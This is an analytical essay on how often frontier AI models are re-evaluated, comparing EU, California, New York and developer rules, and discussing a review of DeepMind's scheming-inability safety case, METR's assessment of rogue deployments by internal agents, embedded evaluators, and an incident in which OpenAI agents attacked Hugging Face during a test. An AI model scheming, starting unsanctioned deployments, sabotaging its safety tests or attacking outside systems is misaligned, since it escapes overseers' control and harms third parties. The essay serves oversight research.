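The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it must assess a model's most serious risks before release and send a report to the EU's AI Office. They must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, and must also update a report if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. METR (2025) has published a template framework for developers, based mainly on the code's safety chapter.

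Developers can skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed or if they will release a more capable one within a month. Exempting unchanged models saves work, but such a model can still become more dangerous, for example when attackers discover a new technique. Developers must also update after evidence of greater risk, but this covers such cases only if they learn of them.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets. It also requires them to review their safety frameworks every year. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

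Fining companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write vague ones, since a promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test every three months. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, so a late risk report under its voluntary policy may not break the law. The fine is also small. In the earlier illustration, four more weeks of testing cost a company $20 million in lost sales, twenty times the maximum penalty for a single violation.

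New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and will require yearly reviews of developers' frameworks and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. Under a US order of June 2026, developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, with no minimum.

The main rules with a stated interval compare as follows:

| Rule | Interval | Other triggers | Reason given for the length | If the developer misses it |
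| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Tests every 3 months | Fourfold effective compute | Catch new tools and fine-tuning; stay inside a sixfold buffer | Officer reports shortfalls to the board |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Tests every 3 months of fine-tuning | Sixfold effective compute | Buffer covers the gap between rounds | Nothing, since it was an aim |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Tests every 6 months | Fourfold effective compute | Avoid rushed tests | Officer tells the board if the risk is material |
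| Anthropic, 2026 | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | Much more capable or riskier model | Allow thorough reports | Yearly outside check of procedures |
| EU code | Updated report every 6 months | Safety case undermined | None | Possible fine under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Summary every 3 months | None for the summary | None | Fine of up to $1 million |

### Do the reasons justify the intervals?

None of these rules derives its interval from a fault rate. The square-root rule also requires the price of an evaluation and the monthly loss from a fault, and no developer has published all three numbers. Setting an interval from a ceiling on risk requires an acceptable probability, which no company has stated. Developers have instead justified their intervals by citing a buffer, their staff's workload, or the lack of a better measure than calendar time.

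The buffer argument is the strongest in principle, because it links the interval to how fast models improve and how far they are from danger. It can be checked against AISI's estimates of how fast the length of hacking task that the best models can do is growing, which were a doubling every 8 months and later every 4.7 months:

| Months between tests | Growth if task length doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
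| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 7 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |

In the earlier example, a company's best model is one doubling short of the hacking tasks the company considers dangerous. Suppose the company tests every six months. At the slower rate of progress, its models would still fall short at the next test, but at the faster rate they would reach the dangerous level nearly six weeks before it. When Anthropic chose a six-month interval in 2024, the slower estimate better matched the available evidence. The same interval now needs a margin of at least a factor of 2.4, or 2.8 if testing takes another month.

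The table applies to new models, not to a frozen one. It also can't show whether a fourfold rule would have required a test before the calendar deadline, because growth in task length isn't the same as growth in effective compute.

Anthropic's other reason is that less frequent tests can be more thorough. That may be right, but the gain in thoroughness has to be large to make up for the longer wait. Suppose a quarterly test finds half of all hidden faults and always misses the other half. Over a system's first year, a half-yearly test would have to find three-quarters of the faults to leave the same exposure. Over two years, finding 58 percent would be enough, because the faults that tests never find make up more of the total exposure. If the quarterly test found more than two-thirds of the faults, even a perfect half-yearly test would do worse in the first year.

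These figures are illustrative. Anthropic hasn't published the coverage of its tests under either schedule, so we don't know whether it rose by half. But the company admitted that some of its evaluations in 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason in writing or choosing the best of several attempts. Coverage was therefore low enough in places for extra time to make a real difference.

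An interval chosen by judgement can still be reasonable. Under the square-root rule, an interval that is twice or half the best one raises the total cost by only 25 percent, so six months is tolerable for any system whose best interval lies between three months and a year. For the imaginary chatbot, whose best interval was about one month, testing every six months would raise the total cost to about three times the minimum. A single company-wide interval will therefore suit some systems much better than others.

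### How long does a safety case stay valid?

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* asks DeepMind for an explicit answer. In the safety case, DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It says a model would need to match the best humans at stealth and adequately understand its own situation to do that. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both abilities.

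Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. They recommended that anyone reviewing a safety case ask how long it is valid and why. They pointed out that DeepMind is itself working to remove the conditions on which its argument rests. A model that understands its situation is a more useful product, so DeepMind has commercial reasons to improve one of the abilities that the model lacks, according to the safety case. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to include a description of the observed behaviour that would make it invalid.

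That amounts to a trigger based on the argument itself, and it would work better than a date if the list of warning signs were right. But the reviewers also doubted DeepMind's theory that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. If a model could do similar damage through one bad change that its overseers accept, DeepMind could miss the danger while watching for stealth, whereas a date would at least force someone to look again.

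The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on the model's release. Some of them work at SaferAI, which produced the framework scores, so the two criticisms are not fully independent. Their paper came out in April 2026, about a year after the model. An outside review this late can improve the next safety case, but it is too late to affect the release decision that this one was meant to support.

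### Assessing whole companies on a schedule

In November 2025, METR announced a plan to periodically assess whole companies (METR, 2025). *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes the pilot with four companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI.

METR assessed whether the companies' internal AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one in February and March 2026, but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

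This arrangement suits risks inside a company better than tests tied to releases do, because a company may never release its most capable model. It also makes skipped tests on variants like GPT-5 Pro less important, since the assessors can ask about all the systems at once. But the planned gap between assessments is about nine months, longer than the interval in Anthropic's policy. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow almost fourfold in that time. METR's prediction that the risk would rise within months also supports a shorter gap.

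METR openly acknowledged the pilot's weaknesses. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and each could redact its own non-public information. METR pushed back only on redactions it considered important, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid enough nor central to its conclusions. In return, no company could veto the public report. A regular schedule would make withdrawals easier to notice, because a company that took part in spring and was missing in winter would have to explain its absence.

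### Evaluators who work inside the company

An evaluator working inside a company doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled evaluation. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data.

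UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which draws on TechCrunch, reports that METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic has two lower tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of government examiners who work inside large banks.

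In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that the comparison with bank examiners works against the company. He said big banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He still preferred the arrangement to nothing. Capacity is a serious concern for METR, which had around 35 employees in the summer and has also agreed to work inside OpenAI.

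OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Apollo will check, for example, whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developers and whether the models have tried to do so during internal use.

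OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something only from talking to employees, it must get formal confirmation from OpenAI or verify the information independently before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators employee-level access in September, and that these agreements provide less.

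Four months is a long time for AI testing, and at its recent pace OpenAI could replace its best model within it. Because the assessors also study models during training, they could see the successor before customers do. After the four months, Apollo's findings will start to go out of date, as those of any evaluation do, unless the company renews the agreement. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is required to renew.

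Evaluators' financial ties to developers raise a further objection. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Leaders of the main developers have signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent auditors, but they still have considerable control over what those auditors see.

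### A minimum testing period before internal use

Shevlane and colleagues suggested a legal minimum testing time before release. Since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a minimum before internal use looks more relevant. It would add a minimum duration to the alignment tests that OpenAI already requires at that stage, so a company in a hurry couldn't cut them short. The EU code treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, which suggests a possible length.

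A minimum testing period before internal use could be expensive, because companies use their newest models to build the next ones. Suppose that a tenth of new models have a serious fault that the tests would find, and that four weeks without internal use cost $20 million. Testing before use instead of during it would then avoid an average of about 0.09 months of use with a serious fault per model, so the wait would be worth the money if a month of such use cost more than about $220 million. A chatbot that leaked emails would do far less damage than that, but a model that sabotaged its own safety tests or started a rogue deployment could do that much. A minimum period would therefore make most sense for models that run for long periods with access to a company's code.

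Developers could shorten the wait by testing earlier snapshots while training continues, as Anthropic did for its uplift trials of Claude Opus 4.6, but they would then need evidence that the final model behaves the same way. A fixed waiting period can also become the standard length for every evaluation, which would leave out uplift trials that take longer than four weeks. Testing also carries risk. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so a waiting period would not have prevented it unless OpenAI had first checked that the test environment could contain the agents.

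Anthropic's current policy lets the company start using a model internally, decide that it poses much greater risks than earlier ones, and publish its analysis up to 30 days after that decision. A legal minimum could require every developer it covered to publish the analysis before internal use, which would remove the competitive reason for any one of them to use a model first. Outsiders would find this hard to enforce because the first day of internal use, unlike the date of a public release, isn't publicly known, but an embedded assessor could confirm it.
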